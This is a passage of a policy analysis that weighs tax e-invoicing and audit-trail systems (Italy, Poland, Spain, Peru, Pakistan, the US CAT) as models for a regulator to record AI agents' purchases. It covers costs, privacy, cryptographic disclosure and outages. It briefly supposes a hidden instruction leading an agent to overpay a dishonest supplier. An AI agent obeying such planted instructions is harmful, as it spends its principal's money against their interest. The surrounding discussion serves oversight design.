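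Reporting systems other than e-invoicing cost a total of about €1.7 billion a year across 11 EU countries. Real-time reporting cost about €1,000 per taxpayer on average, compared with €160 for periodic lists. The difference is partly because Spain's real-time system covers mostly larger firms. It is unclear whether real-time reporting brings in enough extra tax to justify its higher cost. One of the study's two statistical models showed that it reduced the VAT gap by more than periodic reporting did, but the other showed no significant difference in revenue.

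Businesses also saved money when governments abolished older forms. Spanish companies had spent one to five working days a month on two lists that the new system replaced. Luchetta and colleagues estimate that abolishing forms saved businesses in Spain and Hungary a combined €410 million or so a year, or 70 per cent of what real-time reporting cost them. Tax returns that the authority fills in from reported data saved another €23 million in Spain and €33 million in Portugal. Operators of AI agents would save much less this way, because outside securities trading they file few reports that a regulator could abolish.

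E-invoicing can also make invoices cheaper to issue. In Peru, according to Bellon and colleagues, small and medium firms spent an estimated $0.56 on each paper invoice, including printing, postage, delivery and storage, and $0.20 on each electronic one. A firm that issues 1,000 invoices a month would save $4,320 a year. But Peruvian firms had been able to use e-invoices since the mid-2000s and few did until the government required it, so many evidently thought the saving wasn't worth the trouble of switching. A record of an agent's purchase doesn't replace a paper one, so it would only add to the operator's costs.

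### Correcting errors

Fines are a minor expense for businesses. In 2020 Spain fined 0.2 per cent of the businesses in its reporting system and Hungary fined 0.1 per cent. In both countries, fined businesses paid about €3,000 each on average. Czechia fined 4.5 per cent, but those businesses paid only about €220 each.

Staff time probably costs more. SdI rejects over 30 million files a year if the 2020 rate still holds. If correcting each one takes ten minutes and an hour of work costs €20, Italian businesses spend €100 million a year on corrections, several times what the state spends to run SdI. The ten minutes is a guess, and software may correct many files faster.

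Answering the authority's questions adds to businesses' work. Portugal's system compares suppliers' and buyers' data and automatically opens a case when the two don't match. If the business does not correct or explain the discrepancy, the system issues a draft audit report. Requests for information through Portugal's central VAT services doubled between 2012 and 2020, to more than 10,000 a year. In Czechia, requests fell by about 30 per cent between 2015 and 2019 because officials could look up the data themselves. The companies that Luchetta and colleagues consulted saw no link between reporting and the number or cost of audits, though only a handful of companies answered in each country.

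False alarms could make answering queries the largest cost for agents' operators. In the earlier example, an authority received a million records a day, and its model wrongly flagged 9,990 of them. If each query took half an hour to answer, operators would spend about 5,000 hours a day on queries about accurate records.

### What authorities pay

Real-time systems cost the Spanish and Hungarian authorities between €15 million and €70 million each to set up, and €1.5–2.5 million a year to run. Italy's extension of e-invoicing to businesses cost €6 million to set up, probably because its SdI platform already handled invoices to public bodies. The lowest estimate of SdI's running cost is up to €20 million a year, and the highest is €24 million. SdI handles more than two billion invoices a year, so it costs about one cent per invoice to run.

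Luchetta and colleagues calculate that real-time reporting and e-invoicing cost authorities between 0.01 and 0.03 per cent of VAT revenue. These figures cover the reporting system and presumably leave out the cost of most auditors, though the data may achieve little without them.

A regulator of AI agents would have no tax revenue to offset the system's cost. It might also pay more per record, since it would have to check mandates and signatures and handle several kinds of transaction. The US audit trail for securities orders, for example, costs far more to run than SdI, Italy's e-invoicing system.

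### Pakistan's monthly reports

The European figures are in euros, so they give little idea of how large the burden is for a particular firm. Ahmed, Badran, Nawaz and Waseem surveyed Pakistani firms about the cost of preparing and filing VAT returns, including the monthly reports of individual transactions, and compared it with the VAT the firms paid.

According to Waseem, the smallest firms spent more on filing than they paid in VAT. Medium-sized firms spent the equivalent of 40 to 80 per cent of their VAT payments, and large firms around 15 per cent. Over three-quarters of the cost came from reporting individual transactions, though Waseem writes "nearly" three-quarters in a note to one of the charts.

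A firm with large input credits may pay very little VAT, so a cost that exceeds that payment can still be modest. Firms may also overstate their costs to researchers in the hope of lighter rules. But other surveys show the same pattern. In Ethiopia, according to the ICTD, complying with taxes cost businesses 5.4 per cent of turnover on average, and most small businesses found compliance more burdensome than the tax itself.

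In Italy and Czechia, too, micro firms' compliance costs exceed their VAT bills, according to Waseem. Those figures cover everything a firm does to comply. Transaction reporting costs a Czech micro firm about €150 a year, so most of its compliance costs must come from other duties. Pakistan's result is therefore better evidence of what happens when firms have to assemble the data specially, and it can't be applied to a country where accounting software already holds the data and sends it automatically.

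### Weighing revenue against cost

A tax reform can raise revenue and still leave a country worse off. To test for this, Waseem uses a formula from the economists Michael Keen and Joel Slemrod:

welfare change = (φ − 1) × extra revenue − φ × administrative cost − compliance cost.

Here φ (phi) is the value to society of a dollar of public money. If the state collects another dollar, a taxpayer loses one, so society gains only φ − 1 dollars. Each dollar of administrative cost counts as φ dollars because the state could have spent it on something else, while a dollar of compliance cost counts as one because businesses pay it with their own money.

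Waseem sets φ at 1.5 and assumes that reporting raises revenue by 24 per cent. For every 100 of VAT, the extra 24 is worth (1.5 − 1) × 24 = 12 to society. If collecting the extra 24 costs the authority 1 per cent of it, or 0.24, the gain falls by 1.5 × 0.24 = 0.36, to 11.64 before compliance costs are subtracted.

The last term comes from the Pakistani survey. Three-quarters of a large firm's 15 is about 11, and three-quarters of a very small firm's 100 is 75.

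| Per 100 of VAT | Large firm | Very small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Value of 24 in extra revenue | 12.00 | 12.00 |
| Administrative cost | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| Compliance cost of transaction reporting | −11.25 | −75.00 |
| Welfare change | +0.39 | −63.36 |

Waseem concludes that reporting is worthwhile for the largest fifth of firms, which typically pay about 80 per cent of all VAT, and harmful for most others. The conclusion about the largest firms is much less certain, because Waseem says only that their filing costs are below 20 per cent of VAT. At 20 per cent, the reporting share would be 15, which would turn their small gain into a loss of about 3.

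The assumptions are weak in other ways too. The value of 1.5 for φ comes from a study of spending on school buildings in California. With φ at 1.2 the large firm's result falls to about −7, and with φ at 2 it rises to about +12. The 24 per cent is a mid-range figure from studies with results from 5 to 48 per cent, mostly towards the lower end. For Europe, Luchetta and colleagues estimate a gain of only 3.0 to 4.4 per cent. At 4.4 per cent, reporting would be worth about 2 per 100 of VAT before compliance cost, so it would pay only where compliance costs less than that.

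Waseem also applies the same 24 per cent to firms of every size, although in Peru the response came mainly from small and medium ones. A small firm's report may also help the authority check a large customer, and the formula would miss this benefit if researchers credited the extra tax to the customer. Finally, the formula counts each dollar an evader has to pay as a full dollar lost. Someone who thinks evaders have no claim to that money would value the 24 at 36 instead of 12, and large firms would pass easily.

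### The forecast for the EU's VAT reform

The European Commission made its own comparison before it proposed the VAT rules that start in 2030. The table gives its estimates, in billions of euros for 2023 to 2032, from the *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2022).

| | Reporting on cross-border trade | Reporting on domestic trade as well |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to businesses | 11.3 | 43.5 |
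| Cost to tax authorities | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Savings from the changes to reporting | 41.4 | 56.7 |
| Extra VAT from the whole package | 135–177 | 284–367 |

The package also included rules for online platforms and VAT registration, which brought total savings under the narrower option to €50.6 billion. The Commission counts all the extra VAT as a benefit and estimates a net gain of €172–214 billion. Under the Keen–Slemrod formula with φ at 1.5, only half of the extra VAT would count, and the gain would be about €104–125 billion.

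Extending reporting to domestic trade looks less attractive for businesses because it would add €32.2 billion to their costs but only €15.3 billion to their savings. The European Commission also expected a heavier burden on micro and small firms, which are less likely to automate their accounts or trade across borders.

Of the €41.4 billion in savings, €24.2 billion would come from replacing different national requirements with a common one. This is probably the most useful figure for anyone designing a system for agents. If every regulator set its own format, an operator with agents in several countries would have to pay to support each one, and removing the differences later would take years.

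The European Commission still expects the package that the EU adopted in 2025 to save traders over €4.1 billion a year over ten years and to reduce VAT fraud by up to €11 billion a year. Nobody can check these forecasts until the rules have been in force for some time.

### Easing firms into the system

Governments have mostly tried to reduce the burden by starting with large firms. India lowered its threshold in stages, Italy left out its smallest businesses until January 2024, and Spain still exempts most small firms. Peru gave firms that issue few invoices a free online portal, so they did not need to buy software.

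Some governments also waived penalties at first. In the first half of 2019, Italy did not fine a business whose invoice reached SdI by the 15th of the following month, and Poland has a penalty-free first year. Waseem recommends 12 to 18 months without penalties, and a threshold that at first covers only the firms bringing in 70 to 80 per cent of revenue. The government would lower the threshold over three to five years. Smaller firms could send quarterly totals instead of individual transactions.

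Deadlines slipped even for large firms with plenty of staff. The four waves below are the ones Bellon and colleagues used in their study of Peru.

| Firms in the wave | Original deadline | Final deadline | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 238 of the largest issuers of invoices | October 2014 | August 2015 | 10 months |
| 778 large firms | July 2015 | January 2016 | 6 months |
| 520 large firms | July 2016 | July 2017 | 12 months |
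| 11,807 mostly small and medium firms | December 2016 | January 2018 | 13 months |

When the original deadlines arrived, only 40 to 60 per cent of firms had switched. The authority extended every deadline, two of them twice. Adoption then rose above 80 per cent but never reached 100 per cent in any wave, and some firms closed instead of switching. Adoption was also incomplete in Senegal, where the change was simpler. Large taxpayers there had to file and pay online from July 2017, and *Do Electronic Filing and Payment Increase Tax Compliance?* (Czajka, Diouf and Santoro, 2026) reports that about 80 per cent were doing so by January 2018.

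A regulator of agents should therefore expect its first deadline to be delayed by about a year. Agents change so quickly that the record format could be out of date before most operators had adopted it.

### Would agents' records be cheap?

There is a good argument that they would be. Pakistani firms had to turn their books into data, whereas an agent's request to pay is already data. The prototype recorders described earlier add a few milliseconds at most and produce about a kilobyte per history. A million such records would fill about a gigabyte, which costs a few cents a month to store. Nobody would have to type anything in, so each extra record would cost almost nothing.

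Connecting the systems would cost much more. The record for the pump needs the mandate from one system, the purchase order from another, the manager's approval from a third and the payment reference from the bank. The draft record formats differ, and developers change models and tools every few weeks or months. After each change, the operator would have to test whether the gateway still captures everything.

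Small operators can't employ a reporting team and spread the cost over thousands of transactions, as large ones can. If a payment company or software supplier builds the reporting connection once for all its customers, small operators might pay only a modest subscription, though they would then depend on that company.

The Keen–Slemrod test needs one change for agents. Extra tax moves from a business to the state, but preventing harm can be a gain for everyone, so it counts in full:

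welfare change = harm avoided − φ × administrative cost − compliance cost.

The numbers in this example are invented, except Waseem's 1.5 for φ. A large operator's agents make 10,000 reportable purchases a year and a small operator's agents make 200, at an average of $20,000 each. Reporting prevents harm worth 0.05 per cent of spending, or $10 per purchase. Each record costs the authority $0.50 and the operator $0.20. One record in 100 triggers a false alarm, which costs the operator $100 to answer. Keeping the system connected costs the large operator $60,000 a year and the small one $15,000.

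| Per year | Large operator | Small operator |
|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided | $100,000 | $2,000 |
| Administrative cost × 1.5 | −$7,500 | −$150 |
| Connection and maintenance | −$60,000 | −$15,000 |
| Creating and sending records | −$2,000 | −$40 |
| Answering false alarms | −$10,000 | −$200 |
| Welfare change | +$20,500 | −$13,390 |

The cost of creating the records barely affects the result for either operator. The result depends mainly on the fixed cost and the harm avoided, and nobody has yet measured these amounts for a scheme of this kind. If reporting prevented only half as much harm, the large operator's result would be a loss of $29,500.

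The harm is also easy to overstate. When a hidden instruction leads an agent to pay $40,000 for a pump that others sell for $28,000, the factory loses $12,000 but the dishonest supplier gains it. Under a strict reading of the formula, society as a whole loses only what the fraud wastes, such as the time spent on it and on guarding against it. Most people would not count a fraudster's gain as a benefit, but a regulator has to decide whether to count it before calculating the harm.

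For clearance, the sum would also have to include the cost of waiting and of any failure of the authority's system.

For the small operator to break even, its fixed cost would have to fall from $15,000 to about $1,600 a year. A free connection from the regulator, modeled on Peru's portal, might achieve that. Otherwise the regulator could exempt operators whose agents make fewer than about 1,900 such purchases a year, the break-even point in this example for a fixed cost of $15,000. But a similar exemption would be a mistake for bulk transfers of personal data, because a small operator can do great harm with one file.

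## Privacy and state surveillance

These sums leave out the loss of privacy, which is hard to value in money. An invoice must describe what the seller supplied, and the description can reveal a great deal about the buyer. A clinic's invoice, for example, may name the treatment. A supplier's invoices, taken together, show who its customers are, what each one pays and which of them get a discount.

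Before giving an opinion on the national system in December 2021, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, studied a sample of consumer invoices from the trades it considered riskiest. According to Garante Privacy's *Parere sullo schema di provvedimento del Direttore dell’Agenzia delle entrate* (2021), lawyers' invoices usually named the client, the court and the case number, and some gave the alleged crime. When a lawyer had represented a child, the parent's invoice included the child's name. Private investigators had billed for enquiries into a spouse's infidelity. Online shops listed book titles and descriptions of sex toys next to the buyer's tax number, and energy bills showed how much a household used at different times of day. A reduced tariff could reveal illness or poverty.

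An AI agent's records could also reveal why someone bought something. Suppose a woman asks an agent to book fertility treatment near her office and to pay from an account her husband doesn't see. The clinic's invoice would show the treatment and the price. A full record of the agent's work could add her instructions, her workplace, the clinics the agent rejected and the fact that she is keeping the treatment from her husband. A year of such records would show her habits. Even the factory's short purpose entry, "replace the failed pump on line 3", would show a competitor that a production line had stopped.

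### Italy's dispute over full invoices

On 15 November 2018, less than seven weeks before e-invoicing became compulsory between Italian businesses, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, warned the tax agency that the system's design was disproportionate to its legitimate aim. According to Mondaq, the agency had adopted its rules in April without consulting the Garante, although the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) required it to. The agency planned to keep whole invoices, not just the fields it needed for tax, and to put every consumer's invoices on its website even if the consumer had not asked for this.

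The Garante also worried that the accountants and software companies that handle invoices for many businesses could compare data from thousands of firms. ANCE Reggio Calabria's *Fatturazione elettronica, Garante privacy* (2018) reports that the invoice files were not encrypted and that copies could stay on email servers. The Garante's president nevertheless said the authority did not want to delay the launch.

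The two authorities reached a compromise in December. Agenzia delle Entrate's *E-fattura, pronte le nuove regole con l'ok del Garante* announced that the agency would keep a full invoice after delivery only if the seller or the buyer agreed, and would otherwise keep only the tax data. The rules in Agenzia delle Entrate (2018) left the description of the goods out of this data but included a hash of the invoice, so an inspector could later check that a business had produced the original. Italy also barred invoices containing health data from SdI and collected that data through a separate health system. *Protezione dei dati personali e pervasività delle banche dati fiscali*, an academic chapter, interprets the Garante's 2018 decisions as a general rule against mass storage of data with little relevance to tax unless the taxpayer expressly consents.

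The promised deletion was repeatedly postponed. The agency held all the files temporarily while taxpayers decided whether to join the storage service, and extensions moved the deadline for joining from July 2019 to the end of 2021. As a result, the agency still had every invoice sent through SdI since 2019 when the Garante wrote its 2021 opinion.

By then parliament had also changed the law. A decree of October 2019 required the agency to keep the full files until the end of the eighth year after the year of the relevant tax return. The agency and the Guardia di Finanza, Italy's financial police, could use them for tax checks, and the police could also use them for their wider work on economic and financial crime. In July 2020 the Garante rejected the agency's first draft of the detailed rules because it covered the whole population without distinguishing between types of people or data.

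The second draft left descriptions of consumers' purchases out of the database used for analysis. The Garante approved it in December 2021 on several conditions, including extra protection for lawyers' invoices and strict limits on using invoices to investigate consumers. The Garante pointed out that sellers usually don't have to verify who a buyer is. An invoice in the wrong name could make someone appear richer than they are, and the person might not be able to disprove it years later.

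New rules in November 2022 incorporated the Garante's conditions, according to QuotidianoPiù (2022). The table shows who can use the data under the current rules, as published by Agenzia delle Entrate.

| Data | Who may use it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Parties, dates, amounts and tax | Central and local tax staff | Assistance, refunds, risk analysis and automatic checks |
| Descriptions of goods and services, except in sales to consumers or by law firms | Authorised central staff; local staff for a few tasks, such as VAT refunds | Risk analysis and tax checks |
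| Full invoice files | Authorised staff, after asking the taxpayer for the documents | A specific inquiry; access ends automatically when the inquiry does |
| Full files from law firms, each encrypted separately | Staff with a judicial authority's request or approval | Individual cases |

The system logs each time tax staff use the data. Officials may open a consumer's invoices to check a deduction the consumer has claimed, or after an inquiry into the seller finds signs of evasion. The financial police need an agreement with the agency, and the Garante must review that agreement first. The 2018 compromise was based on consent, but that requirement has largely been dropped. Under Agenzia delle Entrate's *Provvedimento AE 24 febbraio 2024 n. 105669* (2024), the agency has stored all accepted files for its online viewing service since 20 March 2024. The Garante therefore won limits on how officials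 use full invoices but failed to stop the agency from collecting them.

Limits on use can change too. In 2021 the Garante warned that a database of this size would attract other authorities, and that people with a legal interest might demand access under Italy's transparency law. It thought parliament might need to restrict the data to the purposes in the 2019 decree. Instead, the budget law for 2026 added a purpose. The agency is now allowed to tell the state's debt collector how much a debtor has invoiced each customer over the past six months, so that the collector can seize the customer's payments before they reach the debtor. Sistema Ratio's *Fatture elettroniche* describes this as turning data used mainly for checks and risk analysis into a way to find money.

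The law sets no minimum debt, according to Pennacini's *Pignoramenti su fatture elettroniche e tutele della rottamazione*. The detailed rules, which must include privacy safeguards, were overdue in April 2026. In June, Il Sole 24 Ore's *Riscossione, spinta ai recuperi con pignoramenti più mirati* (2026) reported plans for 750,000 collection procedures, using e-invoice data to help find money owed to debtors. Collecting unpaid debts is a reasonable aim, and the collector would get totals instead of full invoices. But firms had to hand over the data for a different purpose and could not refuse when the purpose changed.

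### EU limits and the Polish debate

The EU's Court of Justice applied a similar proportionality test in February 2022, in case C-175/20. Latvia's tax authority had asked SS, which runs a classified-ads website, for details of the cars advertised there over several weeks in 2018, including prices, chassis numbers and sellers' phone numbers. It also asked for continuing access or a new list every month. The court held that the GDPR applies to such requests. An authority may ask for data in bulk, but only data it needs for a specific purpose, and for no longer than strictly necessary. The authority must prove that its request meets this test.

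A law on agents' records would have to pass the same test. "Overseeing AI agents" is probably too vague a purpose to justify collecting everything an agent does. "Finding payments that exceed an agent's mandate" would be easier to defend because it shows which fields the regulator needs.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which advises the EU on new laws, suggested another limit in 2019, when the EU was planning to collect data on cross-border payments to fight VAT fraud. It supported collecting data on the businesses receiving the payments but not on the consumers making them, because officials might use the data to study people's shopping habits. The EU's invoice reporting, which starts in 2030, largely avoids this problem by covering sales between businesses, although many of those businesses are individuals trading under their own names. A rule for agents could likewise identify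 the operator and leave out the private person the agent serves.

Poland also leaves invoices to consumers outside the compulsory part of KSeF, so commercial secrecy has been a larger part of the debate there in 2025 and 2026. KSeF keeps full invoices for ten years, and firms worry about who can see their prices and customers, including their own staff. Permission to view invoices generally covers all of a firm's invoices, so a clerk who needs the electricity bills could also see what the board paid for advice on a merger. Firms can avoid this by giving the clerk access only through their own software. An operator would need similar controls, since its agents' records would bring together information that its departments now keep apart.

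### The US Consolidated Audit Trail

The US Consolidated Audit Trail is probably the existing system closest to what a regulator of agents would build. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Regulators took almost five months to publish an explanation, partly because they had to assemble data from many exchanges and brokers. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered the exchanges and FINRA to build the audit trail, a single database of orders, changes, cancellations and trades in shares and options. Firms began reporting to it in 2020 and generally have until the next morning to send each day's data.

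When the SEC approved the plan in 2016, it expected the database to cost roughly $50 million a year to run. By 2025 the annual budget was close to $250 million, about ten times what Italy spends on SdI. The SEC's 2016 estimate for the whole industry, including the brokers' own reporting costs, was about $1.7 billion a year. The database receives hundreds of billions of records a day. At 400 billion a day, it costs about $1 to run for every 400,000 records, far less per record than SdI. A system that collects every step can therefore be very expensive even if each record costs little, which is another reason to report completed high-stakes transactions instead of everything an agent does.

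The original plan would have linked orders to each customer's name, address, date of birth and Social Security number. In 2020 the SEC let firms leave out Social Security numbers and replace full birth dates with the year. In February 2025 it stopped requiring names, addresses and birth years for most individuals. Brokers now turn the Social Security number into a code, which the system uses to give each customer an identifier. An analyst can still see that one person sold the same share through five brokers, and can ask a broker for the name if the trades look suspicious, though this adds some time to each case.

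Some investors object to the database even without names. In a 2024 lawsuit in Texas, they argued that it breaches the US constitution's ban on unreasonable searches, because the government collects everyone's trades without suspecting anyone or asking a judge. The Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that customers have no constitutional protection for records held by their bank, and a broker's records look similar. But in 2018 it required a warrant for a phone company's records of where a customer had been, because they reveal so much about a person's life. A year of a personal agent's instructions and locations is much closer to those phone records, while a factory's purchases resemble bank records.

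In July 2025, a federal appeals court ruled against the SEC because it had not justified letting the exchanges pass all their costs on to brokers. The court did not decide whether the database is an unlawful search. The SEC also began a broader review of the database in 2025, 15 years after the crash, to reconsider what to collect and who should pay.

### The argument over wide access

Some harms, such as the fifty agents' sales of the same bond or a faulty model update, show up only in data from many firms. A regulator that had to name a suspect before seeing any records could not investigate them, because it would have no suspect. Asking for logs afterwards takes time, as the 2010 crash showed. Wide access can also protect privacy, since a regulator that sees data transfers could stop an agent from selling patients' records. Operators and payment companies already hold most of this information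 and use it for profit, while a regulator would at least have to answer to courts and parliament.

Universal reporting also treats operators equally. If officials choose whom to investigate, they may favour well-connected firms or concentrate on groups they dislike. Applying the same tests to everyone reduces this risk, and officials can use the records to clear an honest operator quickly.

The first argument against reporting is that nobody can take the data back once the government has it. One government may collect records to catch faulty agents, and a later one may use them to find people who paid for an illegal abortion or supported an opposition group. Italy put its e-invoices to a new use within seven years through an ordinary budget law, despite having an active data protection authority. People may also stop asking agents for legal or medical help if they expect officials to read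 their instructions. This harm would begin as soon as the system did, whereas nobody has yet shown that reporting would prevent harm by agents. As people use agents for more of their affairs, the government would collect more about them under the same law, without a new vote in parliament.

Commercial secrets need protection too. A supplier that learned the factory's agent is allowed to spend up to $50,000 on a pump would have little reason to offer one for $40,000. Mandates, rejected offers and purchase plans are therefore more useful to rivals than old invoices. Officials may later work for a competitor, some governments own companies in the industries they regulate, and a central database gives thieves one target instead of thousands.

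The case for wide access is convincing for a few fields worth comparing across operators, such as the model's version, the type of transaction and the amount. It is much weaker for instructions and purposes, which are useful mainly for investigating a particular transaction. A regulator would rarely need both kinds of data at the same time.

### Limiting what the regulator sees

**Reporting fewer fields** would be the simplest protection, and Italy's experience suggests that it need not weaken detection much. The tax agency can compare the basic fields with VAT returns and tell businesses about discrepancies, as Agenzia delle Entrate (2024) provided for returns covering 2021. In August 2026, Agenzia delle Entrate (2026) issued rules for working out the VAT of businesses that had filed no return. The Mexican law office that turned out to be an invoice mill stood out because of its totals,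 so it would have been noticed even without descriptions. But without descriptions an authority can't notice that a firm buys only furniture and sells only phones. If agents' records left out the purpose, a regulator could still check the $40,000 against the mandate, but would have to ask for the order to learn that the agent had bought the wrong pump.

If an operator sent only a hash of the order, the regulator could not search for overpriced pumps or add up payments, because a hash does not reveal amounts. Hashes also protect short entries poorly. There are only a billion possible nine-digit Social Security numbers, so a computer can hash them all within minutes and find the match. Adding a long random number before hashing prevents this, but the supplier and the manufacturer would have to share that number to produce matching hashes. Even then, a one-cent difference would look the same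 as a completely different transaction, so the regulator could not tell small errors from large ones.

Firms could keep the records themselves and send the regulator only hashes. The regulator would then need a court's permission to open the records. This gives the strongest protection against casual searches and new uses of the data, because a judge can ask why officials want it. It also rules out most routine cross-matching. The regulator could investigate a complaint about the pump, but it would not discover the fifty bond sales unless it already had a reason to ask all fifty managers. The method works best for content that has little value in bulk, such as the pages an agent read.

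Italy's tax agency stores lawyers' invoices encrypted, but its own system manages the keys, so the protection depends on the agency following its rules. It would be stronger if a firm or an independent body held the key, because officials could not open a file on their own, though they would have to trust the key holder not to lose it.

Aggregate totals would be enough for some of the most useful checks. Operators could report how many payments each model version made and reversed each day. If reversals rose from 0.2 to 2 per cent at many firms after an update, the regulator would know which version to investigate without seeing individual purchases. From totals alone, however, it could not find a missing record or an individual false one, and it would not notice a rare but disastrous payment. Totals can also identify people. The debt collector's figures in Italy are sums, but each sum concerns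 one named debtor and one customer. A regulator that knows the totals for 100 firms and for 99 of them can subtract to get the last firm's figure. It would need minimum group sizes and a ban on such overlapping requests, or random noise in the totals, which would make small changes harder to detect.

Selective disclosure lets an operator reveal some fields of a transaction record and hide others. The operator hashes each field together with a different random number and signs the list of hashes. To reveal the amount but not the purpose, it sends the regulator the amount and the random number hashed with it. The regulator hashes the two together and checks the result against the signed list, so the operator cannot change the amount after signing. The operator must not choose which fields or records to reveal, because it could hide any that show wrongdoing.

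A regulator could deal with this by opening records chosen at random after the operator has sent the signed hashes. Suppose an operator sends 2,000 records, 20 of them false, and the regulator opens 5 per cent. Each false record has a 95 per cent chance of staying closed, so the chance that the regulator opens at least one is about 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. With only one false record, the chance is 5 per cent. Opening a record helps only if inspectors can compare it with the goods or other evidence. This looks like a good compromise for agents. The regulator would receive a few plain fields for every transaction, and the sensitive ones only for its sample and for specific investigations. It would catch repeated fraud fairly well but miss most isolated cases that the plain fields did not reveal.

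**Zero-knowledge proofs.** These go further by proving that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The factory could prove that its agent had stayed within the $200,000 mandate without disclosing any price. For each payment, the gateway would send the regulator a commitment, which is a locked version of the amount:

C = gᵃ × hʳ.

Here a is the amount, r is a secret random number, and g and h are public values in a number system where nobody can feasibly work out how one relates to the other. The random number hides the amount, and the operator cannot later claim to have committed to a different one. Multiplying commitments adds the amounts inside them. If the agent spent $1,200 on seals, $40,000 on the pump and $900 on lubricant, the product of the three commitments is a commitment to $42,100. The operator then supplies a range proof, a short proof that this hidden total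 is between zero and $200,000. It also needs a range proof for each payment, because otherwise it could include a negative amount to make the total look smaller.

The regulator would learn almost nothing except that the recorded payments were within the limit. It could not tell that the pump sold elsewhere for $28,000, and it could find unexpected patterns only by asking operators for new proofs. The proofs, like signatures, do not show that the amounts are true, though a bank could sign each commitment after checking it against the payment. Payments from undeclared accounts would still be missing from the total.

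## Outages, delays and attacks on the reporting system

Encrypted files and zero-knowledge proofs add parts that can break to a reporting system. An outage in a real-time reporting system means the authority learns of transactions late, while an outage in a clearance system may delay the transactions themselves. In Poland, the government and users of its new invoicing system disagreed about whether it had broken down.

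### Poland's first weeks

KSeF became compulsory for the largest Polish firms on Sunday, 1 February 2026. WBJ's *KSeF causing issues with businesses, sparking worries* (2026) reported that this covered about 4,200 firms, and that the system had handled more than 50,000 invoices on the first day and about 720,000 by Monday morning. Later figures from the finance ministry (Ministerstwo Finansów) put the Sunday total higher, at about 320,000. Firms issued 10.4 million invoices in the first full week and 14.2 million in the busiest week, at the start of March.

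KSeF handled this volume, but many users could not log in. The problem began with the Trusted Profile, a free government login for public services. It had already been unavailable on 29 January, according to *Komunikaty*, gov.pl's list of official notices. The newspaper Dziennik Gazeta Prawna reported on 1 February that it had failed again, and on 3 February that users could not log in with a qualified electronic signature either. A day later, firms and their accountants were still unable to log in, and some buyers were getting pro forma invoices, which are only requests for payment.

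Other firms went on invoicing as before. The oil company Orlen told customers it would do so for the time being, and Toyota Leasing Polska hinted at the same by noting that buyers could still deduct VAT from an invoice issued outside KSeF. Polish buyers therefore had much less reason than Italian ones to insist on an invoice from the official system, and sellers faced no penalty in 2026 for ignoring it.

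It is hard to tell how many did, and the ministry said it did not know what share of all Polish invoices went through KSeF. Nearly 5,100 of the largest firms had issued invoices in it by late March, though some may have sent only part of their invoices that way. isp-modzelewski.pl's *KSeF unikamy katastrofy bo fakturujemy po staremu* (2026), a critic's article from May, therefore goes too far in arguing that large firms as well as small ones had given up on KSeF.

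The ministry said that KSeF itself had run stably from the start. Ministerstwo Finansów's *Interpelacja nr 15118* (2026), a reply to a member of parliament, calls the Trusted Profile a system external to KSeF and mentions momentary slowdowns. Another reply, Ministerstwo Finansów's *Interpelacja 15273* (2026), attributes the problems to a sudden jump in Trusted Profile logins. On 14 February the ministry connected KSeF to the national identity system, so that people could also log in through their bank or a government phone app.

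The ministry also pointed out that 94 per cent of KSeF's 128 million logins used tokens or certificates, which don't depend on the national identity system. But accounting software may log in thousands of times while a sole trader logs in once, so the share of firms locked out could be far above 6 per cent. When a member of parliament asked how many logins had failed, Ministerstwo Finansów's *Interpelacja 15189* (2026) gave only the number that had succeeded by 27 February, which was 52.1 million.

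Official notices also mention trouble with KSeF's free web application on 4 and 12 February, and gov.pl lists more on 6 March, which the administration fixed the same day. *The First Month of KSeF Operation* (2026), by the accounting firm PKF Polska, describes error messages, slow numbering and "phantom invoices", which KSeF had accepted and numbered but buyers could not find. Some buyers had to postpone their VAT deductions. The cause may have been the link between KSeF and firms' own software. The ministry advised sellers to send such invoices again, although by then sellers had often entered the originals in their accounts.

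PKF Polska still judged the first month positively, and by July the system was running more steadily, according to eGospodarka.pl's *Pół roku KSeF. System działa stabilniej, ale przedsiębiorców czekają kolejne zmiany*. Money.pl's *Kary za błędy w KSeF?* (2026) reports that in September the ministry was drafting a law to extend the penalty-free period to the end of 2027.

The ministry is probably right that the central servers kept running, but that did not help firms that could not reach them. A regulator of AI agents should count its system as working only if operators can log in, submit a record and get an answer.

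### Fallbacks in Poland and Brazil

Ministerstwo Finansów's *Interpelacja nr 15349* (2026) sets out the four ways Polish law allows firms to issue invoices outside the live system. According to VATupdate's *KSeF outages* (2025), firms do not later have to submit the invoices they issued during a total failure.

| Offline mode | Who decides that it applies | Deadline for sending the invoice to KSeF |
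|---|---|---|
| Offline24, for example when the firm's internet is down | The firm | The next working day after issue |
| Unavailability, for example during maintenance | The ministry | The next working day after it ends |
| Failure of KSeF | The ministry | Seven working days after it ends |
| Total failure, when the country or its infrastructure is under threat | The government, through the mass media | None |

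The ministry never declared a failure in February because it did not think there had been one. Firms that could not log in therefore had only the offline24 option, which had a deadline of one working day, while the login trouble lasted for several. Offline24 also required a digital certificate, and firms had to log in to create one. The tax administration, Krajowa Administracja Skarbowa, had told firms in a leaflet to do this in advance. A small firm that relied on the Trusted Profile and had put this off until February would have been unable to use offline24.

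A regulator of agents could avoid this by letting a measurement, instead of an official, trigger the offline mode. Under EU rules on access to bank accounts, for example, a payment company may presume that a bank's connection is down if the bank fails to answer five requests in a row within 30 seconds each.

In Brazil, each state relies on one of two backup services, one run by the federal government and the other by the state of Rio Grande do Sul. When a state's own server fails, its tax authority activates the backup, which authorises invoices in full, so suppliers have nothing to send later. A supplier can also send a short summary of the invoice to a national server, ship the goods, and submit the full invoice within 168 hours. If the supplier misses that deadline, the server can reject its next summaries. As a last resort, the supplier can print the document on security paper and ship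 without authorisation, again with 168 hours to report.

Sending a summary report during an outage would suit agents well. If the main system failed while an agent was buying a $40,000 pump for a factory, the factory's gateway could send the operator's identifier, the supplier, the amount and a hash of the full record to a second server before paying. The authority would then know about the payment and could ask the operator for the full record.

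### Indonesia, Costa Rica, Ukraine and France

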